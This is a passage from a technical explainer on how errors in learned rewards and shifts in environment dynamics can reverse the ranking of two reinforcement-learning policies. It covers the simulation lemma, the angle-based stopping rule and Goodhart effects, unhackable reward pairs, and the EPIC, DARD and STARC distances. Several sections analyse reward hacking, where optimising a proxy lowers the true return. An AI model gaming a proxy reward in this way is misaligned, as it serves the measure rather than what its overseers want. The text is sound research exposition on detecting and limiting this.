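The example is so severe because failure is permanent. If a failed agent could return to its path with probability 0.1 at each step, A's loss would shrink from 0.081 to 0.008 and A would stay ahead. Under the old dynamics, the failed state would then be worth 0.817, only 0.083 less than a state on the path. Using 0.083 instead of 0.90 as the value span in the simulation lemma would lower the limit on A's loss from 0.089 to 0.0082, very close to the actual loss.

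Kearns and Singh describe this kind of recovery through the mixing time, which is roughly how long a policy must run before its starting state stops affecting which states it visits. They also define a return mixing time, after which the average reward is close to its long-run level from any starting state. The return mixing time can be much shorter, because a policy may spend a long time moving among states that all give the same reward. A ranking depends only on differences in value, so slow movement among equally good states doesn't affect it.

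The worst case also assumes that the dynamics change everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest total variation distance with an average over the state-action pairs the policy visits. If A spent only 1% of its discounted time on a stretch with changed transitions, the limit would fall by a factor of 100. This average is hard to compute because it requires the policy's occupancy measure under at least one of the two environments, and a change early on can send the policy into states it rarely visited before.

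As with shifts in the mix of prompts, effects that both policies share cancel out of the margin. Suppose B's path acquires the same 0.001 risk as A's. A's return falls to 0.819 and B's to 0.773, so A's lead shrinks only from 0.050 to 0.045. A would stay ahead at any shared failure chance below 1. Applying the simulation lemma to each policy separately doubles the bound, which would allow the margin to fall by 0.178. Lobel and Parr use the same doubling to bound the loss from planning in a wrong model.

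In physical tasks, a change in the dynamics may only displace the next state a little. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, study deterministic environments where the dynamics, the reward and the policy are all Lipschitz. In normalised terms, they prove that the return changes by at most

reward error + γL_r(1 + L_π) / [1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)] × displacement per step.

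L_r, L_π and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the reward, the policy and the dynamics. The result requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1, so the discount must shrink the importance of an initial displacement faster than the displacement grows. If that product is 0.5 and L_r(1 + L_π) is 1, a displacement of 0.001 at every step lowers the discounted return by at most about 0.002. A cliff edge violates the condition because two nearly identical positions lead to very different next states.

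Timor and colleagues checked the inequality on 525 combinations of environment, policy and model error, and it held every time. The bound was typically 29 times the actual change on a standard family of linear control problems and 286 times on synthetic ones, but in the worst cases the actual change reached 99.9% of the bound. A typical ranking is therefore much safer than the bound suggests, but dividing the bound by 29 would underestimate the change in the worst cases.

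### Changes in dynamics and reward together

If the reward changes by at most ε_R at every state-action pair and the dynamics by at most e, the simulation lemma shows that the normalised return changes by at most ε_R + γe / (1 − γ). At a discount of 0.99, this bound multiplies the dynamics error by 99 and the reward error by 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that reward error is less severe than model error. On the failure path, the reward would have to fall by 0.05 at every step to remove A's lead, while a failure chance of 0.0006 would be enough to remove it.

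Adding the two effects slightly overstates their total. If A's path yields 0.89 instead of 0.90 and also carries the 0.001 risk, A's return is 0.810, a loss of 0.090. The separate losses of 0.010 and 0.081 add up to 0.091, which is too high because an agent that has already failed cannot also lose the 0.01. Lobel and Parr's tight bound accounts for this.

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine all three changes for episodes of H steps. They add up the value a policy loses at each step by not taking the best action, and bound the difference between this total in deployment and its estimate from training. They measure shifts in the starting state and the dynamics by Wasserstein distance, and assume that no reward changes by more than φ.

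| What changes | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 2 L_s H × Wasserstein distance |
| Dynamics | 2 L_s (L_p + 1) H² × Wasserstein distance |
| Reward | H(H + 1) φ |

L_s measures how steeply values change between nearby states, and L_p measures how far a change in the dynamics can push the state distribution at each step. For H = 100, a shift in the dynamics has at least 100 times the weight in the bound of an equally large shift in the starting state. The reward term is also quadratic in H, but only because each step's loss is a difference of two values, and each value adds up all the remaining rewards. An ordinary total return over H steps would change by at most Hφ.

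The bound is less useful for proving that one policy ranks above another. It covers one policy's losses rather than the margin between two. It also includes terms for learning error, one of which does not shrink with more training, so the bound stays above zero even when nothing shifts. Finally, it assumes that the state distribution drifts by at most a fixed amount per step, which excludes environments where small displacements multiply.

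Qian and colleagues used two small grid tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking, to test the prediction that larger shifts do more harm. During training, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one at rates from 0% to 70%, and in deployment it never did. The difference between training and deployment losses grew with the rate. This supports the prediction, but the experiment did not test whether the harm grows with H² or measure how often two policies swap ranks.

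## How wrong can the reward be before two policies swap places?

When the prompts and dynamics are held fixed, whether errors in the learned reward reverse the ranking of two policies depends on how those errors line up with the differences between the policies.

### Which errors count

Let the error at a state-action pair be the true reward minus the learned reward. Returns are linear in the reward, so the true margin between A and B is

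true margin = learned margin + Σ [μA(s, a) − μB(s, a)] · error(s, a).

An error therefore matters only to the extent that one policy visits the pair more often than the other. If both policies spread their probability over many responses, errors that vary randomly between responses mostly cancel in this sum, even if each is large, but errors that correlate with a difference between the policies do not.

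Suppose 80% of A's answers in the running example are long, against 30% of B's, and the learned reward is 0.10 too high on every long answer. This error inflates A's lead by 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05, so A's true lead is 0.02 rather than 0.07. An error of 0.14 on long answers would reduce the true lead to zero.

### A limit on the error everywhere

Developers don't know the error pair by pair, but they may be willing to assume that it is nowhere larger than some number d, in either direction. Its span is then at most 2d, and the span inequality, which *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves, applies to the error under the two occupancy measures:

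|true margin − learned margin| ≤ 2d × TV(μA, μB).

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same step to the reward instead of the error, to bound the difference between two policies' returns.

In the running example, the occupancy measures are 0.5 apart, so the margin changes by at most d and the order holds for every d below 0.07. Bounding the two returns separately would give a threshold of only 0.035. The 0.07 threshold can't be raised without further assumptions, because the two policies tie if the true reward is 0.07 lower than the learned one on every response that A gives more often than B, and 0.07 higher on all others.

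The bias of 0.14 towards long answers is equivalent to this worst case, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy ranking. An error of −0.14 on long answers and 0 on short ones therefore has the same effect as −0.07 and +0.07. In the one-step case, a separate constant for each prompt also cancels, so d only has to cover errors in comparing responses to the same prompt.

In tasks with many steps, the occupancy measures can be further apart. The two paths in the failure example share no state-action pairs, so their distance is 1, and A's lead of 0.05 is safe only for d below 0.025. For similar policies, the performance difference lemma implies that if the action distributions are at most δ apart in every state, the occupancy measures are at most δ / (1 − γ) apart. With a discount of 0.99 and a δ of 0.001, the occupancy distance is at most 0.1, so the margin can change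 by at most 0.2d. As with context shifts, similarity does not necessarily make an order safer. Policy C, the mixture of A and B, leads B by 0.007 at an occupancy distance of 0.05, so the limit on d is again 0.07.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use a version of this bound for language models. Their learned reward for a token is its log probability under a model trained on demonstrations, minus its log probability under an earlier checkpoint of that model. They sum rewards over at most H tokens without discounting, and prove that if an update raises the learned return by m, it raises the true return by at least m − 2Hd. This is the bound above with the occupancy distance set to its maximum of 1. The distance can be large even for similar models, because the state is the whole text so far, so two responses never return to a common state after their first different token.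 If the next-token distributions are 0.01 apart everywhere, the occupancy measures over 500 tokens can be as much as 0.80 apart.

As with context shifts, the inequality also limits the regret from keeping A after a flip. The regret is at most 2d times the occupancy distance, minus the learned margin. In the running example with d = 0.10, this bound is 0.03.

### A joint budget for new prompts and wrong rewards

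A context shift and a reward error can use up the same margin. As we saw, a shift of size e in the mix of prompts lowers the learned margin by at most 0.2e. The responses of A and B are 0.5 apart in every context, so their occupancy measures stay 0.5 apart under any mix, and the reward error removes at most another d. The order is safe while

0.2e + d < 0.07.

With e = 0.1, d must be below 0.05 to guarantee that the ranking holds. With e = 0.2, it must be below 0.03, and at e = 0.35 no error is allowed. These limits are exact because the two worst cases can happen together. When e = 0.1, for example, 0.1 of the probability can move from easy to rare prompts while the reward is wrong by 0.05 against A on every response.

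The calculation is more complicated if the policies differ more on some prompts than on others. Suppose their response distributions are 0.45 apart on easy prompts, 0.50 on hard ones and 0.85 on rare ones, so that the average distance under the old mix is still 0.50. After the shift of 0.1 towards rare prompts, the average rises to 0.54. The error can then remove up to 1.08d from the gap between the policies, and the limit on d falls from 0.05 to 0.046. Whether or not the distance varies by prompt, d must also bound the error on rare prompts, where developers usually have the fewest labels to check it.

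### Measuring the error as an angle

A limit on the size of the error can rule out a reward that ranks all policies correctly. If the learned reward is exactly twice the true one, the ranking is unchanged, but the error is as large as the true reward itself. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the angle between the two rewards, which does not depend on their scale.

The angle is measured after each reward is projected onto the directions in which one occupancy measure can differ from another. This projection removes the parts of the reward that can't affect any ranking. With a single context and a single step, it means subtracting the average reward over all actions from each action's reward. If the angle between two projected rewards is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

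Now suppose the learned reward ranks A above B, and take any angle θ up to 90 degrees. According to their theorem, some reward within angle θ of the learned one ranks B above A if and only if

learned margin / ‖μA − μB‖ < sin θ × ‖projected learned reward‖.

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The paper's unnormalised occupancy measures give the same ratio.

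The proof can be drawn with three arrows. One runs from B's point to A's point in the space of occupancy measures, and the other two are the projected learned and true rewards. Let α be the angle between the first arrow and the learned reward. The learned margin is the product of these two arrows' lengths and cos α. Dividing both sides of the condition by the length of the reward gives cos α < sin θ, which is the same as α + θ > 90°.

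- **No flip at or below 90 degrees.** B ranks above A only if the true reward makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the arrow from B to A. That angle is at most α + θ, because going from the arrow to the true reward by way of the learned reward can't be shorter than going directly.
- **A flip above 90 degrees.** Turn the learned reward by θ directly away from the arrow, in the plane that contains both. The new reward makes an angle of α + θ with the arrow and so ranks B above A.

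The paper states the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but the formula works only up to 90 degrees, because the sine falls again beyond that. At 180 degrees the condition would rule out every flip, even though the candidates would include the exact opposite of the learned reward.

### Three actions

Suppose there is one context and three actions, with learned rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0. Subtracting their average, 0.6, gives the projected reward (0.4, 0.2, −0.6), which has length 0.748. We compare policies that each always take a single action. Any two different policies of this kind are √2 apart.

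| Actions compared | Learned margin | Margin / distance | Flip possible beyond | Nearest rewards that give a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.2 | 0.141 | 10.9° | 0.9, 0.9, 0 |
| Second and third | 0.8 | 0.566 | 49.1° | 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 |
| First and third | 1.0 | 0.707 | 70.9° | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 |

For the first row, 0.141 / 0.748 = 0.189, which is the sine of 10.9 degrees. An angle of 30 degrees between the learned and true rewards could therefore swap the first two actions, but not move the third above either.

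Angles are hard to compare between tasks, because actions that no policy takes also affect them. Suppose we add 1,000 actions that neither of the first two policies ever takes, half with a reward of 1 and half with a reward of 0. The margin, the distance and the limit on d (0.1) stay the same, but the length of the projected reward rises from 0.748 to 15.8, and the angle at which the two policies can swap falls from 10.9 degrees to 0.5. A language model has far more possible responses than this, nearly all of them gibberish, so an angle taken over all responses would be of little use for judging the few that a model actually writes.

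In the discussion under their post on the paper, Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the angle weights all state-action pairs equally. Two rewards can therefore seem close on the pairs people observe but be far apart by this measure. They argue that equal weights reflect whether two rewards agree across most situations, which is a kind of generalisation. This argument is reasonable for a small grid where a policy might end up anywhere, but much less so for text.

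### When training lowers the true return

The theorem also explains why, during training, a policy's true return often rises at first and then falls as the policy gets better at earning the learned reward. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The three actions are enough to produce this effect. Suppose the true rewards are 0.8, 1.0 and 0, which puts them at an angle of about 22 degrees to the learned rewards. Training starts with a policy that picks actions at random, and always changes it in the direction that raises the learned return fastest.

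| Stage | Probabilities of the three actions | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Third action drops to zero | 0.56, 0.44, 0 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

At first the policy moves in the direction of the learned reward, so α is 0 and the true return has to rise. Once the third action reaches zero probability, the policy can only shift probability from the second action to the first. That direction is 79 degrees from the learned reward, and 79 + 22 is more than 90, so the true return no longer has to rise. In larger problems, training reaches many such boundaries in turn. Karwowski and colleagues show that α never shrinks along a path of steepest ascent, so the risk grows as training continues.

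Their remedy is to apply the theorem to each training step. Given an upper limit θ on the angle, training stops before the first step for which

gain in learned return / distance between the two occupancy measures < sin θ × ‖projected learned reward‖.

No earlier step can have lowered the return under any reward within θ, but the next step would lower it under at least one of them. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, which the corollary to the theorem states correctly. With θ = 22 degrees, the rule stops the example at the second stage, where the true return peaks at 0.89. If the learned reward had been correct, however, stopping there would have given up 0.09 of a possible gain of 0.40.

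To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments (grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with random transitions). In each, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in varying proportions to get learned rewards at different angles to the true one. They then trained policies with increasing optimisation pressure. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a fall in the true return. Small falls were far more common than large ones. Falls tended to be larger at larger angles, although the correlation was only 0.29. The number of states made no clear difference.

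The 19.3% figure depends on how the experimenters sampled environments and rewards, and it counts a fall of any size, so it can't serve as an estimate for reward models in use. It does show that random differences between two rewards can cause a fall, even without an elaborate loophole in the reward.

The stopping rule prevented every fall in these experiments, at a considerable price.

| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping | Median |
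|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid with random rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The ranges cover two ways of applying optimisation pressure, which gave nearly the same results. Stopping early raised the true reward in some runs, by as much as 62%. But the rule is designed to prevent a fall in any reward within the angle, and most of those rewards would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule when avoiding a fall matters more than reaching the highest return. Unlike developers, the experimenters could compute the angle between the two rewards, because they had chosen both.

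### Where a limit on the error could come from

In a comment on the same post by Karwowski and colleagues, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a learned reward is within d of the true one everywhere, the policy that ranks first under it falls short of the truly best policy by at most 2d. But when the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the reward no longer even roughly matched what the British wanted. The theorem still holds, but its assumption looks doubtful, because the limit on d or θ has to hold even in situations nobody foresaw. Labelled data can show that errors are small on average in the states the base policy visits, which is a weaker claim.

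A limit on the reward's error may be hard to derive from the way the reward was learned. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study rewards inferred from a person's behaviour. This inference needs a model of how people act on their preferences. A standard choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely; the Bradley–Terry formula has the same form for two options. If the model is correct and the person's behaviour is fully known, the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly. But Skalse and Abate conclude that a very mild mistake in the model can cause very large errors in the reward.

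Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference for one response corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6, and a 99.9% preference to 6.9. If labellers click the wrong button in slightly under 1% of cases, and the model of their behaviour doesn't account for this, the learned difference can be off by 2.3. Errors are smaller near a tie, but a smaller error can then be enough to change the ranking. For example, if labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers 53.5% of the time, this adds 0.14 to the learned reward of long answers, which is enough to cancel A's lead in the running example. More labels from the same people would not help, because they would have the same bias.

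A more direct way to estimate θ, suggested by Karwowski and colleagues, is to compare the learned reward with a costly but trusted evaluation, such as expert judgement. They also sketch a procedure that trains until the stopping rule applies, collects more information about the true reward, and continues with a better estimate and a smaller θ. Overestimating θ only makes the rule stop training too soon, but underestimating it voids the guarantee, and the true return may then fall as far as it would have without the rule. If a team only wants to compare policies A and B, it seems better to have the experts judge responses from both. That gives an estimate of the true margin, so the team doesn't need a limit on every possible error.

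Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a correlation instead of an angle. They weight each state-action pair by how often a reference policy visits it, and assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of ρ under these weights. For a reward learned from comparisons, the natural reference is the base policy. Let G be the amount by which a new policy's learned return exceeds the base policy's, in standard deviations of the learned reward, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of its occupancy measure from the base policy's. They prove that the new policy's true return is higher than the base policy's by at least

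ρG − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − G²),

in standard deviations of the true reward. For positive ρ and G, this is above zero exactly when G / √χ² is greater than √(1 − ρ²). The condition is the angle theorem again, with ρ as the cosine of the angle and √χ² as the distance between the policies.

Suppose the base policy picks among the three actions at random, and the new policy always takes the first. Then G is 0.93 and χ² is 2, so the ratio is 0.65, and the new policy ranks higher under the true reward as long as ρ is above 0.76. Adding a thousand actions that the base policy almost never takes would hardly change this threshold, which removes the main defect of the unweighted angle.

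The weight is zero in regions the base policy never visits, so the correlation places no limit on the true reward there. The theorem therefore covers only new policies that stay within the regions the base policy visits. The value of ρ is also an assumption. Liu and colleagues treat it as a setting, with lower values for more caution.

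## When do two reward functions order all policies alike?

An error in a learned reward affects the comparison between two policies only if it changes one policy's expected return more than the other's. But a team that reuses the reward doesn't know which policies it will have to rank, and training may reach almost any policy. To guarantee correct rankings, the learned and true rewards would have to order every pair of policies the same way.

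### Three changes that leave every comparison intact

So far, rewards have depended on a state and an action. They can also depend on the next state s′, as in a game that gives points for reaching a particular square, so we now write R(s, a, s′).

Positive scaling multiplies every reward, and therefore every return, by the same positive number. Doubling the rewards in the chatbot example only doubles A's lead, from 0.07 to 0.14.

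Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. The amount added on arriving in a state cancels, after discounting, with the amount subtracted on leaving it one step later. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same on average for every policy, so the ranking doesn't change. In the failure example, the two paths have rewards of 0.90 (A) and 0.85 (B) per step and a discount of 0.99. Suppose every state on B's path has a potential of 1 and all others 0. B's reward is then 0.85 + 0.99 = 1.84 on the first step, about twice A's, but only 0.84 on every later step. Its return is 0.01 × 1.84 + 0.99 × 0.84 = 0.85, the same as before shaping.

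Adding a constant to every reward is shaping with the same potential everywhere. In the one-step case γ is 0, so shaping subtracts a separate constant for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula leaves this constant undetermined.

Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 1 and 0 can become 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. An outcome with probability zero doesn't affect the average, so its reward can be anything.

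In environments with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions order all policies alike if and only if some combination of shaping, scaling and redistribution turns one into the other. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) attributes this theorem to Skalse and Abate.

Scaling and shaping preserve the order under any dynamics, but redistribution preserves it only under the dynamics used to compute the average. Suppose two learned rewards differ only on the step from A's path into permanent failure. One gives this step the usual 0.90, and the other gives it 50, because the training data contained no such step. As long as failure is impossible, the two rewards order all policies alike. If the chance of failure rises to 0.001 per step, A's return is 0.819 under the first reward and 0.864 under the second. B's return is 0.85 under both, so the first reward now ranks B higher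 and the second ranks A higher.

### A reward that never reverses a pair

Under a weaker requirement, a learned reward might be acceptable if it sometimes misses a difference between two policies but never puts the worse one first. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards unhackable if no two policies rank one way under the first and the opposite way under the second. Ties under either reward are allowed. They prove that, over the set of all policies, this requirement is barely weaker, because two rewards are unhackable only if they order all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same return.

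Two reward functions can rank actions the same way but rank policies differently, because policies can randomise. Suppose three actions have learned rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and true rewards of 1.0, 0.7 and 0. A policy that always takes the second action has a learned return of 0.80 and a true return of 0.70. A policy that takes the first action 75% of the time and the third otherwise has a return of 0.75 under both, so the two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders.

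An interior point of the solid of occupancy measures can move slightly in every direction within that solid. If two rewards point in different directions, some small move raises one return and lowers the other. This is also true where the learned return is high, so the two rewards can still rank policies differently even if we compare only policies that score well.

Finite sets of policies are different, because they may not contain two policies where switching from one to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that every finite set allows at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of rewards. Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean.

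| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Learned reward | Can a pair of policies reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom beat kitchen alone |

Leaving out the kitchen is harmless in the first row only because the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. If it could clean the attic half the time, that policy would have a higher learned return than always cleaning the kitchen (0.5 against 0) but a lower true return (0.5 against 1).

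A learned reward is therefore safer to use for ranking twelve finished policies than for training. The twelve form a finite set, which a learned reward can order correctly without being equivalent to the true one. Training moves through a continuum of policies, where any non-equivalent reward that doesn't value all policies equally must reverse the order of some pair. Skalse, Howe and colleagues suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training, not as objectives to optimise. They also admit that their definition is conservative, since one reversed pair makes two rewards hackable, however small the difference in return. A distance between rewards can instead be used to estimate how much return a reversal could lose.

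### Why plain distance misleads

The L2 distance between two rewards, which is the Euclidean length of their difference, is an unreliable measure of how differently they order policies. Take three actions with rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6, and divide these by 1,000. The L2 distance between the resulting reward and its negative is only 0.0015, although the two order all policies in opposite ways. As we saw, a change of scale can also put two equivalent rewards far apart.

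Better distances compare rewards after canonicalising and normalising them. Canonicalising replaces each reward with a standard version, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by terms that don't affect how policies rank. Normalising then divides that version by its size.

The three actions from the previous section have learned rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0 and true rewards of 0.8, 1.0 and 0. Subtracting each set's average gives (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) and (0.2, 0.4, −0.6). These vectors have the same length, and after dividing both by it, the distance between them is 0.378. The tiny reward and its negative would be 2 apart, the largest possible distance.

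### EPIC, DARD and STARC

With many steps, canonicalising is harder because it has to remove an unknown potential. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It starts from m(x), the average reward for leaving state x with a random action and landing in a random next state. The canonicalised reward of a transition is then

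R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γ × m(s′) − γ × (average of m).

All random states, including those in the last average, come independently from one chosen distribution, and the random actions come from another. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, then R(s, a, s′) and m(s) both fall by 1, so their difference stays the same. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way against γ × m(s′), and the last term removes what is left on average. The EPIC distance is

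√((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two canonicalised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale, so it takes care of normalising too. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and in the three-action example it is 0.189, half the L2 distance after normalising.

EPIC requires no knowledge of the dynamics, but it does require the reward for moving between any two states, including moves that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data contain such a move, so the learned reward for it is arbitrary. Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), replaces m(x) with n(x), the average reward for leaving x with a random action and landing in a state that can really follow. The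 canonicalised reward becomes

R(s, a, s′) − n(s) + γ × n(s′) − γ × k(s, s′),

where k(s, s′) is the average reward for moving from a state that can follow s to a state that can follow s′. The correlation step is the same as in EPIC. The final term can still include impossible moves, because the second of these states need not be reachable from the first, but such moves are usually closer to possible ones than teleporting is.

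STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that remove redistribution as well as shaping. The version that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues use most starts from any fixed policy, for example one that acts at random, and computes its value V under the reward in question. In normalised returns, the canonicalised reward is

C(R)(s, a) = (1 − γ) × (average of R(s, a, S′)) + γ × (average of V(S′)) − V(s),

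with both averages over the next state S′ under the real dynamics. (The paper's own version is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which disappears in the next step.) One then divides by a norm, such as the L1 or L2 length, and measures the distance with the same norm or another.

This canonicalised reward is the advantage function of the fixed policy. The performance difference lemma implies that two rewards order all policies alike if their advantages for that policy are the same up to a positive scale factor.

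| Distance | Changes it ignores | Required knowledge of the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scaling, shaping | None |
| DARD | Scaling, shaping | A model that predicts next states |
| STARC | Scaling, shaping, redistribution | Samples of next states, and the value of one fixed policy |

### Soundness and completeness

Let J₁ be the return under the true reward R₁, and J₂ the return under the learned reward R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

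J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The maximum and minimum are over all policies, so their difference is the full range of true returns. For any pair of policies, a sound distance therefore limits the true return lost when the learned reward ranks the worse one higher.

It does not limit the number of flips. If many policies are nearly tied, thousands of pairs can be reversed even when the distance is tiny, though the difference in return within each pair is very small. The distance is symmetric, however, so swapping the two rewards in the definition gives a condition for a single pair. If A's learned margin over B is greater than U × d times the range of learned returns, A also ranks above B under the true reward.

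A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The distance must also be 0 if each reward gives all policies the same return. Completeness means that a large distance always indicates a real risk. Both constants can depend on the environment, but not on the rewards.

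All STARC distances are sound and complete. The proof of soundness is short for the three-action example. Let u₁ and u₂ be the true and learned rewards after the first two steps, and let Δ be the action probabilities of π₁ minus those of π₂. If the learned reward does not rank π₁ above π₂, then Δ · u₂ ≤ 0, and therefore

Δ · u₁ ≤ Δ · (u₁ − u₂) ≤ ‖Δ‖ × d.

The length of Δ is at most √2. To return to the scale of the true reward, we multiply by the length of the canonicalised true reward, which for three actions is at most 0.82 times the range of returns. U is therefore 1.15, and at a distance of 0.378 the loss is at most 0.44. The actual worst case is a loss of 0.36, between a policy that always takes the second action and one that takes the first action 80% of the time and the third otherwise. Both have a learned return of 0.80, but their true returns are 1.00 and 0.64.

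The general proof is similar but has larger constants. Its last step works because canonicalising removes every part of the reward that can't affect returns, so a reward that is still large afterwards must produce a large range of returns.

To prove completeness, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues use the fact that the solid of occupancy measures contains a small ball. The angle between two standardised rewards is at least proportional to the distance between them. They can then pick two opposite points on the ball that have the same return under the learned reward, but whose true returns differ by an amount that grows with the angle.

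Any two distances that are both sound and complete therefore agree up to constant factors, both with each other and with the projected angle from the previous section. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. They are right about which rewards count as close, but the constant factors matter in practice. If U is 20, for example, a distance of 0.05 guarantees nothing, because the bound equals the whole range of returns.

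### What EPIC loses and gains by ignoring the dynamics

Gleave and colleagues proved a bound for EPIC that covers only the policies that are optimal for each reward. In normalised returns, choosing the policy that is best for the learned reward loses at most

16 × K × ‖R₁‖ × (EPIC distance),

where ‖R₁‖ is the L2 norm of the true reward. K is a number large enough that, at any one time step, neither optimal policy visits any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for 100 states and four actions.

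Skalse, Motwani and colleagues extend this kind of bound to any pair of policies, but they still compare the loss with the size of the reward instead of the range of returns. The reward can be large even when all policies have nearly the same return. For example, we can add the same large rewards to both the earlier tiny reward and its negative, on transitions that can't happen, and choose them so that shaping can't remove them. These shared rewards dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to 0. The two reward functions still order all policies in opposite ways, so EPIC is not sound in any environment.

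EPIC is not complete either. Suppose only one action in one state ever gives a nonzero reward. The first reward function gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.01 if it moves to a second state, and the second reward function swaps these values. Whatever the dynamics, both functions rank policies by how often they take that action, so they order all policies alike, but their EPIC distance is above 0. Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound for DARD, and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues found an environment in which DARD is not complete.

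Unlike STARC, EPIC covers changes in the dynamics. If the distributions it uses cover all transitions, an EPIC distance of 0 means that the two rewards order all policies alike in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. Its regret bound also holds in untested environments. A STARC distance of 0 guarantees the same order only under the dynamics used to compute it. The two rewards that differ only on the step into failure (0.90 in one, 50 in the other) have a STARC distance of 0 until the dynamics make failure possible.

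Skalse, Motwani and colleagues do not regard this as a serious limitation, because one can compute STARC with samples from the new environment. That answer works when the new environment is available. It doesn't help a team that wants to know now whether its ranking will survive an unknown change. On the other hand, a distance that covers all environments can't also be complete for each of them. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, policies don't differ in return, however different the rewards are. (This assumes that the rewards depend only on the states.)

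*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* illustrates this advantage of EPIC with two rewards for a grid of nine squares, called Path and Cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same best policy. If it sometimes slips, the best policy under Path stays on the direct route, while the best policy under Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid falling into a square with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which reveals the difference before any slipping occurs, whereas training a policy on each reward in the original grid would not.

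### How well the distances predict lost return

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They measured how strongly each distance correlated with regret between policies that were optimal for the two rewards.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with L2 norms | 0.856 |
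| STARC with L1 norms | 0.873 |

STARC's canonicalisation did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of norms. But the choice of norm could matter more than the choice of canonicalisation. With one pair of norms based on the largest single reward, the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation dropped to 0.052. A variant that removed shaping but not redistribution could match STARC if the norm gave no weight to impossible transitions. Much of STARC's advantage in this test therefore probably comes from ignoring such transitions. The test also provides little evidence about the worst case over all pairs of policies, which soundness concerns.

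In large environments, the STARC distance between two reward functions has to be estimated. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues did this in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with an 11-dimensional state, comparing the true reward with four others. Their estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

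The estimated distances are in the expected order but are too inaccurate to use in a bound. According to the paper, all noise increases the result because the calculation adds up absolute values. That fits the shaped copy but not the negative, whose estimate was below its exact distance of 2. More likely, independent noise in the two canonicalised rewards pulls every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

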